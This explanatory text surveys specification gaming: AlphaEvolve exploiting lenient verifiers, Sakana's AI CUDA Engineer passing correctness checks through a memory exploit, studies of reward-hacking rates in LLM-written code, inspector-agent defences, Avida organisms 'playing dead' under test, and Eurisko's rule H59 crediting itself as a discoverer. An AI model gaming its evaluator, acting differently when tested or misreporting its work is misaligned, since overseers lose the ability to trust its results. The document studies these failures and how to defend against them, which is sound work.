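In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the problems and equalled it on 36.

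One problem is to place as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Flat triangles count too, so no point may lie halfway between two others. The previous record was 110 points. Its discoverers suspected that 112 were possible but could not find such an arrangement in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after being given the researchers' hint that the best arrangements were probably almost symmetrical, with most points near the edge.

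This is easy to check. The 112 points form 227,920 triples, and the squared distance between two grid points is a whole number, so a computer can compare distances without rounding.

The check also doesn't depend on how AlphaEvolve found the points. The candidates in this experiment were search programs, each given a fixed time, typically about 100 seconds, to look for a good arrangement and scored on the best one it found. The 112 points are a valid answer even if the winning program was full of bugs. When the program itself is the product, such a check is not enough, because the program also has to work on inputs that nobody has tried.

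### Fast kernels that skipped the work

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor). Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the equivalent operations in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

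Sakana published the kernels, and outside users tested them. In a statement copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company credited readers such as main_horse with discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". The system had used a memory exploit in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and it had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* includes the company's apology and its promise to revise the paper and the results.

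The evaluator accepted output that the kernel had not computed. An evaluator of this kind typically runs a trusted reference program, then runs the candidate kernel on the same input and compares the two outputs. The reference program may release its memory with the answer still in it, and the candidate may then be allocated the same block for its own output. If the candidate writes nothing there, the block still holds the right answer and the candidate passes. If the reference program takes 2 milliseconds and the idle kernel takes 0.02, the evaluator reports a hundredfold speed-up, and the search selects the idle kernel over any that computes the answer.

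Running the candidate before the reference program would expose this trick, as would filling the memory with meaningless values before the candidate runs. Both precautions are easy to implement, but the test's designer has to think of them.

Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much such faults can inflate a result. Sakana's new system made kernels for 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark, with an average speed-up of 3.13 times. Excluding the faulty tasks lowered the average to 1.49 times. Some of the cheating kernels had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. These figures come from different models and a new version of the search, so they are not a retest of the February kernels.

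Some tasks had needlessly slow reference programs, which made any competent kernel look good. In other tasks, the correct outputs were so close to zero that rounding errors could dominate them, so a kernel that returned only zeros might fall within the permitted error. KernelBench also tested each kernel on inputs of a single size and shape. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes this as a gap between what the benchmark tested and the implicit requirement that a kernel work for every shape it accepts. The remedy is to test kernels on other, held-out shapes.

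Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values and measures speed in more than one way. They also had language models screen each kernel before the slower test on real hardware. On sets of only 30 kernels, the models judged correctness with 73% to 82% accuracy, depending on the type of error. This accuracy is useful for deciding which kernels to test first, but much too low for screening to replace the hardware test.

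The original kernels remained in circulation, in an archive of about 30,000 that Lange and his co-authors had called a "verified" dataset in the February report. For *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), researchers wanted to compare their own kernels with that archive. On each of 59 problems, they had to start with the fastest supposedly correct kernel and work down the list, rejecting any that gamed the task or merely called PyTorch, until they found an acceptable one or ran out.

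### Loopholes in mathematical checks

A search can exploit weak evaluators even in mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up of a problem instead of solving it. In his blog post on the project, copied in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, Tao calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the group's verification code, such as overly lenient scoring of approximate solutions.

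Some false results came from checking a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.3)(x − 0.4) passes because it is zero at 0.3 and 0.4 and positive at the other test points, but at 0.35 it equals −0.0025. Testing every hundredth would catch this function but not (x − 0.30)(x − 0.31). A finer grid makes the violations smaller but doesn't rule them out, so a valid check needs an argument that the condition also holds between the points.

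Rounding is another weakness. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to arrange a given number of points and lines so that as many points as possible lay on lines. The line y = x/49 passes through the point (49, 1), but in ordinary floating-point arithmetic a computer stores 1/49 inexactly, and multiplying the stored value by 49 gives 0.9999999999999999. An evaluator that requires exact equality misses this point. One that allows a small error also counts points that are only close to a line, and a search that maximises the count can accumulate such points.

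Georgiev and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept were fractions, so that the evaluator could do exact arithmetic. Some arrangements of points and lines cannot exist on a whole-number grid, so the search could no longer find them.

A search also needs partial credit to make progress, as Thompson found with his circuits, and partial credit can reward answers that are only nearly right. Another problem asks whether seven endless cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Two of them touch when their central lines are exactly 2 units apart. Counting the touching pairs would tell the search nothing about a near miss, so Georgiev and colleagues added up the squared errors,

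∑ (2 − distance between the two lines)²,

over all the pairs. AlphaEvolve brought this total down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. Even so small an error is not a proof that the cylinders touch, though other mathematicians had already proved that seven can. To stop the search from exploiting rounding errors with almost parallel cylinders, the evaluator also required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of 100 units.

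The group made another kind of repair in its work on a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, where the task is to find the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so the researchers instead divided the solid into tiny cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. Any remaining inaccuracy could then only lower the computed volume. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's best sofa at 1.84 but claim only 1.81 as certain, which still exceeds their estimate of 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

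Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to find the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. Both can be true, because a first scoring rule is quick to write but its loopholes appear only when the search finds them. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* calls for either a computer to confirm a result without human help or an expert to certify it.

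### How often searches exploit their evaluators

The accounts so far show that exploits happen, but not how often. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for exploits in 600 recorded runs at IBM. The runs covered three evolutionary methods and five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, wrote the programs. The researchers checked whether the best program from each run had actually done its task.

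| Task | What the scorer accepted | Winning programs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Serving requests to a language model | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data between sites | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data between sites | A plan that misstated its own price | 2 of 113 |
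| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Spreading points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The scorers for the last two tasks validated every output, and Oved and colleagues treat these tasks as controls. The comparison supports validation but doesn't isolate its effect, because the controls are different problems from the other tasks. A cleaner experiment would run the same task with and without validation.

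Even three exploits among 120 winners matter, because anyone who runs a search many times will use the best program overall, and an exploit can easily be the best. On the scheduling task, one method appeared to beat independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from scratch, by a factor of 5.06. Without the exploits, the factor was 1.02. Selection also spread the exploit within runs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used it, as did more than a third of all candidates.

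Rerunning a suspicious program does not always reveal a false result. The broadcasting simulator calculated the price of a plan from data that the program supplied, so a second run produced the same false price. Oved and colleagues caught these programs only by comparing the supplied data with the real network.

The researchers repeated the three system tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and found no scheduling exploits among 118 winners. This is weak evidence that the Gemini model is less prone to them. If every winner had been equally likely to be an exploit, all three exploits would have come from gpt-5-mini about one time in eight. Both models are also small and no longer new. The checks could find only the failures the researchers had thought to look for.

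*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, reports much higher rates. It examines thousands of attempts by coding agents to improve a program step by step. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second, more realistic set. In 73.8% of the KernelBench attempts and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a benchmark of optimisation problems, the score rose on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. The share grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

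These percentages are not comparable with Oved's. A program that serves 2% of requests has clearly failed, whereas one that improves only on the visible tests may be a legitimate attempt that overfitted. The paper calls both reward hacking. Its result for longer runs is still relevant to evolutionary search, which also checks hundreds of edits against the same tests.

### Which defences help

The most reliable repairs make the evaluator check a requirement that its designers had assumed would be met. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which stored data a language model should keep when its memory is limited. Two evolved rules kept everything, because the evaluator never compared the number of items kept with the limit. Adding one line to the evaluator fixed this.

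The same search produced a second exploit. The search ran on OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, in which markers show which part of a program may change. OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers when it applied edits, and its standard prompt didn't mention them. A program from round 1,264 scored well by changing code that was supposed to be locked. The researchers rejected it and instead reported a program from round 1,073 that happened to leave the locked code unchanged. The search had already discarded that program.

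Asking a model to look for cheating has had mixed results. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, prompting the agent to criticise its own work, at random times or after a sudden jump in score, lowered the rate of cheating on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It did not consistently help on ALE-Bench and sometimes made the problem worse.

Having a second agent inspect the programs may work better. In the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), this agent reads each program that passes the evaluator and bars any it judges to be an exploit from becoming a parent. This guards against the spread of a trick through the search as well as a false final result. Evidence that such inspectors work comes from *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents rather than evolutionary search. In its tests,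 language models were good at recognising clear cases of reward hacking, and held-out tests improved detection little. Unclear cases are harder, and a search that runs long enough may find programs that fool the inspector too. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited.

Language models can also write new tests to block known exploits, but these tests need checking. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 61.9% of such tests failed on the correct solution. An evaluator that used them unchecked would reject good programs along with bad ones. Running each test on a known correct solution first catches this, but open research problems usually have no known solution.

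### Compared with blind mutation

Random mutation finds simple loopholes without any knowledge of code. GenProg evolved a sorting program that returned an empty list, and a kernel that leaves its output memory untouched is no more complex. Random edits could probably also have produced a schedule that leaves out 297 transactions.

A model's knowledge should matter more when an exploit has several parts that must fit together. The broadcasting plans with false prices, for example, still had to deliver the data and supply the false figures in the right format. A model trained on a lot of similar code can write such a plan in one edit, whereas most random changes would break the format. A full programming language also lets the model use files, clocks and memory unless the evaluator blocks them, while traditional genetic programming offers only a short list of operations.

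The prompt may also help a trick spread. It includes programs that have scored well, so one successful exploit can become an example for edits to unrelated programs. But language models are trained mainly on code that people wrote to do a job, which may lead them towards ordinary solutions that a random search would rarely reach. Oved's experiment cannot show which effect is larger, because language models wrote the programs on both sides of its comparison. Finding out would require testing random edits and model-written edits against the same flawed evaluator, with equal numbers of candidates.

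The case that exploits are easier to explain is stronger. Thompson and Layzell never fully explained one small circuit, even with a second paper, whereas a model-written program is ordinary source code, often with meaningful names and comments. AlphaEvolve's model can also introduce an edit with a paragraph on why it should help. That prediction may be wrong, but the edit shows exactly what changed between parent and child, so a reader investigating a sudden jump in score knows where to start.

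However, readable code can still be hard to understand. Georgiev and colleagues found the search programs behind many of their best constructions hard to interpret, but they could work with the constructions because they could check each one separately. Sakana's customers would have had to run the kernels themselves to check them.

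## Self-copying programs that became parasites or hid from their experimenter

A digital organism is a program that copies itself inside a simulated computer, makes occasional copying errors, and competes with its relatives for memory and processor time. In all the searches described so far, separate software copied, altered and scored the candidates. The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, the best-known world of digital organisms, and first let it run freely on 3 January 1990. It soon contained programs that had lost their copying code and multiplied by running their neighbours' copying code.

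### A world without a task

Ray's 1992 working paper *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a shared memory of about 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup. Each organism has its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns. An organism may write only to its own block of memory and to a second block it requests for its offspring, but it may read and run instructions in any block.

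When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing organisms from the top of a queue. New organisms join at the bottom, and those that cause errors move up, so old and faulty ones tend to go first. Tierra has no fitness function. An organism becomes common if it copies itself quickly and avoids removal for long enough.

Several computer scientists warned Ray that random changes to machine code would produce nothing but junk, so he designed a more forgiving machine language with only 32 instructions, none containing a number. An ordinary program jumps to another place in the code by giving an address, but a Tierran program gives a pattern built from two do-nothing instructions, 0 and 1. The system then looks for the nearest complementary pattern, so 0011 leads to 1100. It usually searches 200 to 400 instructions in each direction, which can take it into another program's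 block of memory.

Ray wrote the first organism, the ancestor, by hand. It has 80 instructions and does nothing but copy itself:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning (1111) and its end (1110), and works out its length from their addresses.
2. It requests a block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying code, marked 1100, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
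4. It divides. The copy gets a processor of its own, and the parent goes back to step 2.

The system flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also flips random bits elsewhere in the soup, but less often. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result.

Ray ran the self-copying programs inside a simulated computer partly for safety. He thought code evolving on real machines might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate because they kept changing.

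### A parasite from one flipped bit

The marker for the copying code, 1100, differs from the end marker, 1110, by a single bit. An organism born with that bit flipped finds an end marker in its middle and measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It therefore copies only those 45 to its offspring, which lack the copying code.

These short programs have no copying code of their own, but they can reproduce by using a neighbour's. When one of them calls for copying code, the system searches for the nearest 1100 and may find it in a neighbour. The short program's processor then runs the neighbour's code. Because the short program has already stored its own location and length, the code copies the short program and then returns control to it. The neighbour loses no processor time, but it now has another competitor for memory.

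Copying takes ten processor steps per instruction, so the shorter parasite needs roughly 460 steps for each copy and the ancestor 813. If every organism gets turns of equal length, a parasite can make about seven copies while a host makes four. Ray could also make turns proportional to an organism's length, which almost removes the advantage. The communities whose ecology he studied in detail all ran under settings that favoured short programs. Although there was no fitness function, the way he divided processor time affected which programs spread.

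A parasite on its own finds no copying code, so its call fails. The failure counts as an error and moves the parasite closer to removal by the reaper. The same thing happens to most parasites once they have crowded out the hosts. Their numbers then collapse, the hosts recover, and the parasites spread again, in a cycle like that of predators and prey.

### Resistant hosts and hyperparasites

Some runs came to consist mostly of programs with 79 instructions, which parasites repeatedly failed to invade. Ray tested one of these hosts by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two copies of it. The parasite multiplied a little and then died out, whereas it persisted indefinitely with the ancestor. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could live with the resistant host, although 14 other programs of the same length could not. Ray does not explain how the resistance worked or how the descendant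 got around it.

He could explain the hyperparasites, hosts that took over the processors of their parasites. One of them had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. When a parasite ran the hyperparasite's copying code, the code continued into the hyperparasite's own routine instead of returning control to the parasite. That routine measured the hyperparasite again and stored its location and length in the parasite's processor. From then on, that processor made copies of the hyperparasite, and the parasites went extinct.

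This left a soup full of close relatives. Programs then appeared that could copy themselves only next to a similar program. To measure itself again, such a program jumped to a pattern at the end of its neighbour, and its processor ran on from there into the program's own beginning. Short programs then invaded by sitting between two of these cooperators and capturing the processor as it crossed from one to the other. The whole sequence took about a billion processor steps.

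| Program | Instructions | How it made copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own code |
| Parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own code |
| Parasite able to live with the resistant host | 51 | With a neighbour's copying code |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | With its own code and the processors of parasites |
| Cooperator | 61 | Only next to a similar program |
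| Cheater | 27 | With processors captured between cooperators |
| Smallest independent program | 22 | With its own code, in 146 steps |

### Whether the parasites were unintended

The parasites are better described as unplanned than unintended, because Ray wanted organisms to evolve structures that he had neither designed nor imagined. By that standard they were a success. They had no task to evade, and Lehman and colleagues list them under convergence with biology rather than under badly specified fitness functions.

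The timing surprised Ray, who recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993) that he had expected to spend years redesigning the computer and testing better organisms on it. The ancestor was only a program for finding bugs in the simulator.

One organism does look like specification gaming. In a run of 15 billion steps, Ray gave each organism turns in proportion to its length, measured by the size of its memory block. This setting was meant to favour neither long programs nor short ones. A program found at the end of the run had 36 instructions but doubled its measured length before requesting memory, so it occupied a block of 72 and received twice the processor time. It had also evolved a loop that copied three instructions per pass. Together, the two changes let it copy each instruction in the equivalent of three steps, compared with the ancestor's ten.

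Ray also failed to stop evolution by turning off mutation alone. Parasites made copying errors that mixed pieces of different programs, probably because they could not distinguish live code from dead or half-finished code. For his ecological experiments, Ray did stop evolution by setting mutation to zero and requiring every offspring to be an exact copy, so he exaggerated when he wrote in his 1993 essay that he was "no longer in control".

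### A test that fast mutants passed by not copying

*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes Avida, a later system that lets the experimenter set tasks. Each new program replaces whatever occupies a randomly chosen cell of a grid, so programs that copy themselves faster tend to leave more descendants. A program that performs a task, such as a logical operation on input numbers, gets extra processor speed and can copy itself sooner.

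Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind Avida, wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates. To separate robustness against mutations from the benefit of doing tasks, he tried to block every mutation that made copying faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, the system paused at each mutation and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

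Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually found that the test always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to reproduce in the test. In the main population, where the inputs varied, they did the tasks and copied quickly.

Selection is enough to explain this. Suppose that an ordinary organism copies at speed 1 and that a task doubles the speed:

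| Mutant | Speed in the test | Speed in the population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never does the task | 1 | 1 | Survives, with no advantage |
| Always does the task | 2 | 2 | Deleted |
| Does the task but stops on the test's inputs | 0 | 2 | Survives and spreads |

The last mutant needs only a condition that halts its program when it receives certain numbers. Mutation can produce this condition by chance, and without the test it would be useless or slightly harmful. With the test, this is the only fast mutant of the three that survives. If it starts as one organism among 1,000 and its line doesn't die out by chance early on, its descendants double twice in the time the others double once, so they outnumber the rest after about ten rounds of ordinary copying.

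Lehman and colleagues call the behaviour "playing dead", but the organism needs no knowledge of Ofria, the test or its purpose. The deletions alone explain the behaviour, whatever intentions one might ascribe to AI models that behave differently under test.

The test may even have helped preserve the trick. If the system also measured parents in the test, an organism that stopped there had a recorded speed of zero. The system would then delete any offspring that lost the stopping condition, because it would look faster than its parent. Offspring that kept the condition could accumulate further improvements undetected. This is only a possibility, because the anecdote does not specify how the system measured the parents.

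Ofria responded by drawing the test's inputs from the same random distribution as the main population's. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now used the random inputs to do the tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test and therefore passing.

In a simple calculation, this makes a line grow faster if the task speeds up copying enough. Suppose the task makes copying four times faster. Half of the offspring tested survive. Of these survivors, half copy at speed 4 and half at speed 1, for an average of 2.5. Even if every newborn were tested, the line would grow at 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 times the rate of one that never did the task. In fact only mutants were tested, so the line lost fewer offspring. An organism that always did the task would lose every offspring tested.

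Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent as the experiment ran and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. He no longer relied on measurements from a separate environment, where an organism could behave differently.

The experimenter's own account includes a cause and two attempted remedies, but not the evolved code or the number of runs in which this happened.

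### A step counter fitted to two paths

The program of another surprising Avida organism has been fully analyzed. Grabowski and colleagues wanted to study the evolution of memory, so they rewarded organisms for following a path across a grid. An organism could sense only the cell it occupied, which contained food, a signal to turn, or nothing if it lay off the path. Each new path cell doubled the organism's processor-speed bonus, and each step off the path cancelled one doubling.

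Nothing marked the end of the path, so the researchers thought the best possible organism would take one step too many, notice that it had left the path, and stop. In one of 50 populations, an organism evolved that avoided this mistake on some paths and so earned twice the bonus.

The organism evolved on four paths, two with only right turns and two with only left turns. In the original analysis, the organism reached the end of the right-turn paths, turned round and walked back while it finished copying itself. On the left-turn paths, it still stepped one cell off the end. Lehman and colleagues overstate this result when they describe the organism as stopping exactly at the trail's end.

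The program's layout determined the number of steps. An instruction in the walking loop stored its own position, 128, in the organism's processor. A counter started at 1 and rose by one with each step, so the loop ended after 127 steps, when the counter reached 128. Both right-turn paths happened to have 127 steps after their third turn. Around generation 9,625, a mutation inserted one instruction before the loop, which moved the position-reading instruction to 128, and the organism completed the right-turn paths for the first time.

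Grabowski and colleagues had not intended the paths to share this number. Like the networks that alternated between eating and not eating, the organism benefited from an accidental regularity in the experimenters' setup and failed when that regularity disappeared. When the researchers lengthened a familiar right-turn path, the organism turned back before the end. On a longer, unfamiliar right-turn path, it walked the whole way but never finished copying itself. On an unfamiliar left-turn path, it went the wrong way at the first turn.

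This is overfitting rather than specification gaming. The organism did follow the paths it evolved on, and it followed two of them better than its designers had thought possible.

### Limits of open-ended change

Ray hoped to bring his system to the threshold of a digital Cambrian explosion, a sudden growth of diversity like the one that filled the early oceans with animals, and thought intelligence might follow. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995), he still thought such worlds could do this but described them as in their "primordial state".

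In his own runs, under conditions that favoured short programs, the organisms shrank to a certain length and then stopped making progress, however long he let the run continue. Some runs stopped at 30 instructions, others at 27 or 22. The 22-instruction program proves that the others could in principle have been shorter, but no series of small, useful changes seems to have led there from the longer programs.

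In runs that favoured neither short nor long programs, lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million steps. Ray had not seen a population move to a substantially different range after that, so these runs did not become steadily more complex.

Later Avida work shows that evolution can sometimes cross such barriers. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments by Richard Lenski's group in which organisms could evolve to test whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, the most complex logical task in their world. About half of the populations succeeded, and their programs used from 17 to 43 instructions for the task. Some of the successful lines had acquired harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness in half, before another mutation completed the function. These are real inventions, but much smaller than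 the ones Ray hoped for, and they arose in a world where tasks earned rewards.

Selection sometimes cannot remove a trait that has become harmful. In Aevol, another digital evolution system, researchers evolved organisms that released a substance useful to their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon stopped, but a few consistently continued because the genes for the substance overlapped with genes the organisms needed to survive, and a mutation that damaged one usually damaged the other.

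Lehman and colleagues cite a digital evolution experiment in which organisms could evolve their own mutation rate. The organisms evolved to have no mutations at all, although researchers had generally expected this ability to improve the results. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that avoids them does better for a while, but it can't adapt any further. The problem went away in experiments that did not force selection to favour short-term gains.

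## Eurisko, the program that rewrote its own rules

The organisms in Tierra and Avida changed mainly through copying errors. In *EURISKO* (1983), Douglas Lenat describes a program whose rules could write, alter and delete other rules. Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began the project in 1976 as a successor to AM, his program for finding interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. In *Learning from AM*, Ritchie (1991) recalls that AM seemed to show that computers could make original discoveries. But AM used a fixed set of rules of thumb that worked poorly in the new areas it discovered, so Lenat wanted a program that could also learn new rules.

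### Rules stored as records

Eurisko kept everything it knew in records called units. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* compares each one to a box containing slots filled with information. These are some of the slots in the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a space-battle game:

| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Offensive weapon, defensive weapon | The classes it belongs to |
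| Worth | 100 | How useful the gun is on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400 | How useful the record has been to Eurisko |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or rule that made the record |

The worth values of the gun and the record both started at 500, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The gun's value fell because simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it. The record's value fell because Eurisko had spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and found little.

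Rules were units too, with slots for their conditions and actions. Eurisko used them in three nested loops:

1. Choose a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic has an agenda, a ranked list of tasks.
2. Take the top task and check whether the reasons for doing it still hold. If its rating drops below that of the next task, put it back and try again.
3. Run the rules that might help with the task until they finish or the time runs out, and record the results.

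Eurisko's rules could add new tasks, records or rules. For example, one rule added a task to generalise any operator that had often succeeded. Rules counted as operators, so one such task was to generalise a rule called H12. H12 began with a quick test of several conditions joined by "and", and Eurisko made a copy that used "or" instead. The copy passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original.

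Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, and another forbade ever changing the main connective in a slot. Since most of these bans were probably too broad, Eurisko applied each one only some of the time and tracked the results. Two became permanent, one of them in altered form. This is self-modification at the deepest of the four levels, because the surviving rules governed how Eurisko made later ones.

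Lenat had also stored the main loop as units, so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but its attempts always produced bugs.

### A rule that listed itself as a discoverer

One of the first rules that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. At first, nobody could see why. Lenat monitored the rule and found that whenever a conjecture with high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers.

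Lenat doesn't give the formula for credit, but invented numbers show the effect. Suppose every rule starts with a worth of 500 and gains 40 points for each valuable conjecture that lists it as a discoverer. Three honest rules find ten such conjectures between them:

| Rule | Conjectures found | Conjectures credited | Final worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 660 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 620 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 620 |
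| H59 | 0 | 10 | 900 |

H59 gains as much as the other three rules combined. Splitting the 40 points equally among the listed discoverers would not solve the problem, because the legitimate rules would lose half their reward and still rank below H59. H59 would finish with 700 points, rule A with 580, and rules B and C with 560 each.

Eurisko preferred rules with higher worth when other considerations were equal, so H59 could take precedence over rules that had found something. Eurisko might also have treated H59 as a good candidate for generalisation, which could have spread the trick to new rules, though Lenat does not report this happening.

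He also doesn't explain what change produced H59. Like the program that deleted the files of correct answers, H59 altered records its evaluator relied on. Deleting the files gave every candidate a perfect score, whereas H59 raised only its own worth.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code in a "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify.

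Lenat doesn't list what the meta-level contained. Protecting the calculation of worth would not have been enough, because H59 could still falsify the information that went into it. The protected code would also have had to control which rules could add names to the list of discoverers, or check that each name belonged there.

### Rules that damaged the program

Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. This rule was itself machine-made, and by luck it was among the first deleted. If Eurisko had deleted 20 such rules in random order, this one would have had a 15% chance of being among the first three. On average, nine or ten others would have been deleted before it.

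Eurisko, which Lenat wrote in the programming language Lisp, also edited some of its own code. In Lisp, EQ tests whether two things are the same object in memory, while EQUAL, which can be slower, tests whether their contents match. Eurisko correctly conjectured that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and then began swapping one test for the other in its own code. Two separate copies of a list pass EQUAL but fail EQ, so replacing EQUAL with EQ usually introduced a bug, although a few swaps were improvements.

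Eurisko also put an EQ test in front of EQUAL, which unexpectedly made EQUAL faster. This exposed a fault in that version of Lisp, whose EQUAL test was needlessly slow when both inputs were the same object.

In a later and more destructive discovery, Eurisko singled out atoms, the basic symbols of Lisp, and could then wreck the environment it ran in by overwriting part of them. Lenat writes that this was hard to prevent once Eurisko was able to do it.

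### Fleets built from loopholes

In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of Traveller, a science fiction role-playing game, each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on warships, and the fleets then fight. The rules fill more than 100 pages. Lenat chose the game partly because the tactics are usually trivial, so the designs decide most battles. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, so one ship has something like 10^50 possible designs.

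Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game. Eurisko started from a fleet of 20 large ships, close to what the game's designers had found best with their own computer model. It altered the design, simulated battles between fleets, and looked for a general rule that would explain why one had won. The changes were random at first, but the rules it extracted restricted later ones. Eurisko worked much like an evolutionary search that revises its own mutation step as it runs.

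The fleet it produced for 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. Lenat gives the usual course of a battle:

| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

In the first exchange, Eurisko's fleet lost three times as many ships as its opponent, but only 16% of its strength, while the opponent lost 25%. Eurisko's fleet destroyed the last enemy ship in the fifth exchange.

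The fleets exploited several oddities in the rules. A hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most ships also carried a single laser, which was of little use in combat but could absorb hits under the rules for assigning damage.

Eurisko found another exploit by accident. In one simulation, the only survivor of a poor fleet was a tiny lifeboat that the enemy could not hit in round after round, and Eurisko adopted the design. The rules let players withdraw and repair damaged ships, so a losing side could leave the tiny ship in front, repair the rest, and in effect restart the battle. In the 1981 final, Lenat told his opponent that he could repeat this until he was winning. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

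The organisers banned repairs and changed other rules for 1982. Eurisko won again, with a fleet of mostly very fast ships without armour. Its 1981 rule of choosing nearly extreme values still helped. That year, the rule had meant 96 ships instead of the permitted 100, and agility just above the minimum.

The game's designers had not foreseen such fleets, so from their side this looks like specification gaming. But Lenat wanted to win, so for him Eurisko worked as intended. He acknowledges that it mostly found unrealistic loopholes and that few of its findings would apply to a real navy. He thinks Eurisko's lack of common sense helped, because human players applied ideas that hold in real life and so left much of the game unexplored.

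People could come close to Eurisko's solution, however. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. Lenat doesn't mention a program behind it, so a person presumably designed it.

### Lenat's share of the work

Eurisko used about 1,300 hours of computing time on this game, usually overnight. After every 12 hours or so, Lenat went through the results, deleted rules he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. At that rate he intervened about a hundred times.

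Lenat credits about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and adds that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the importance of the rest and corrected errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

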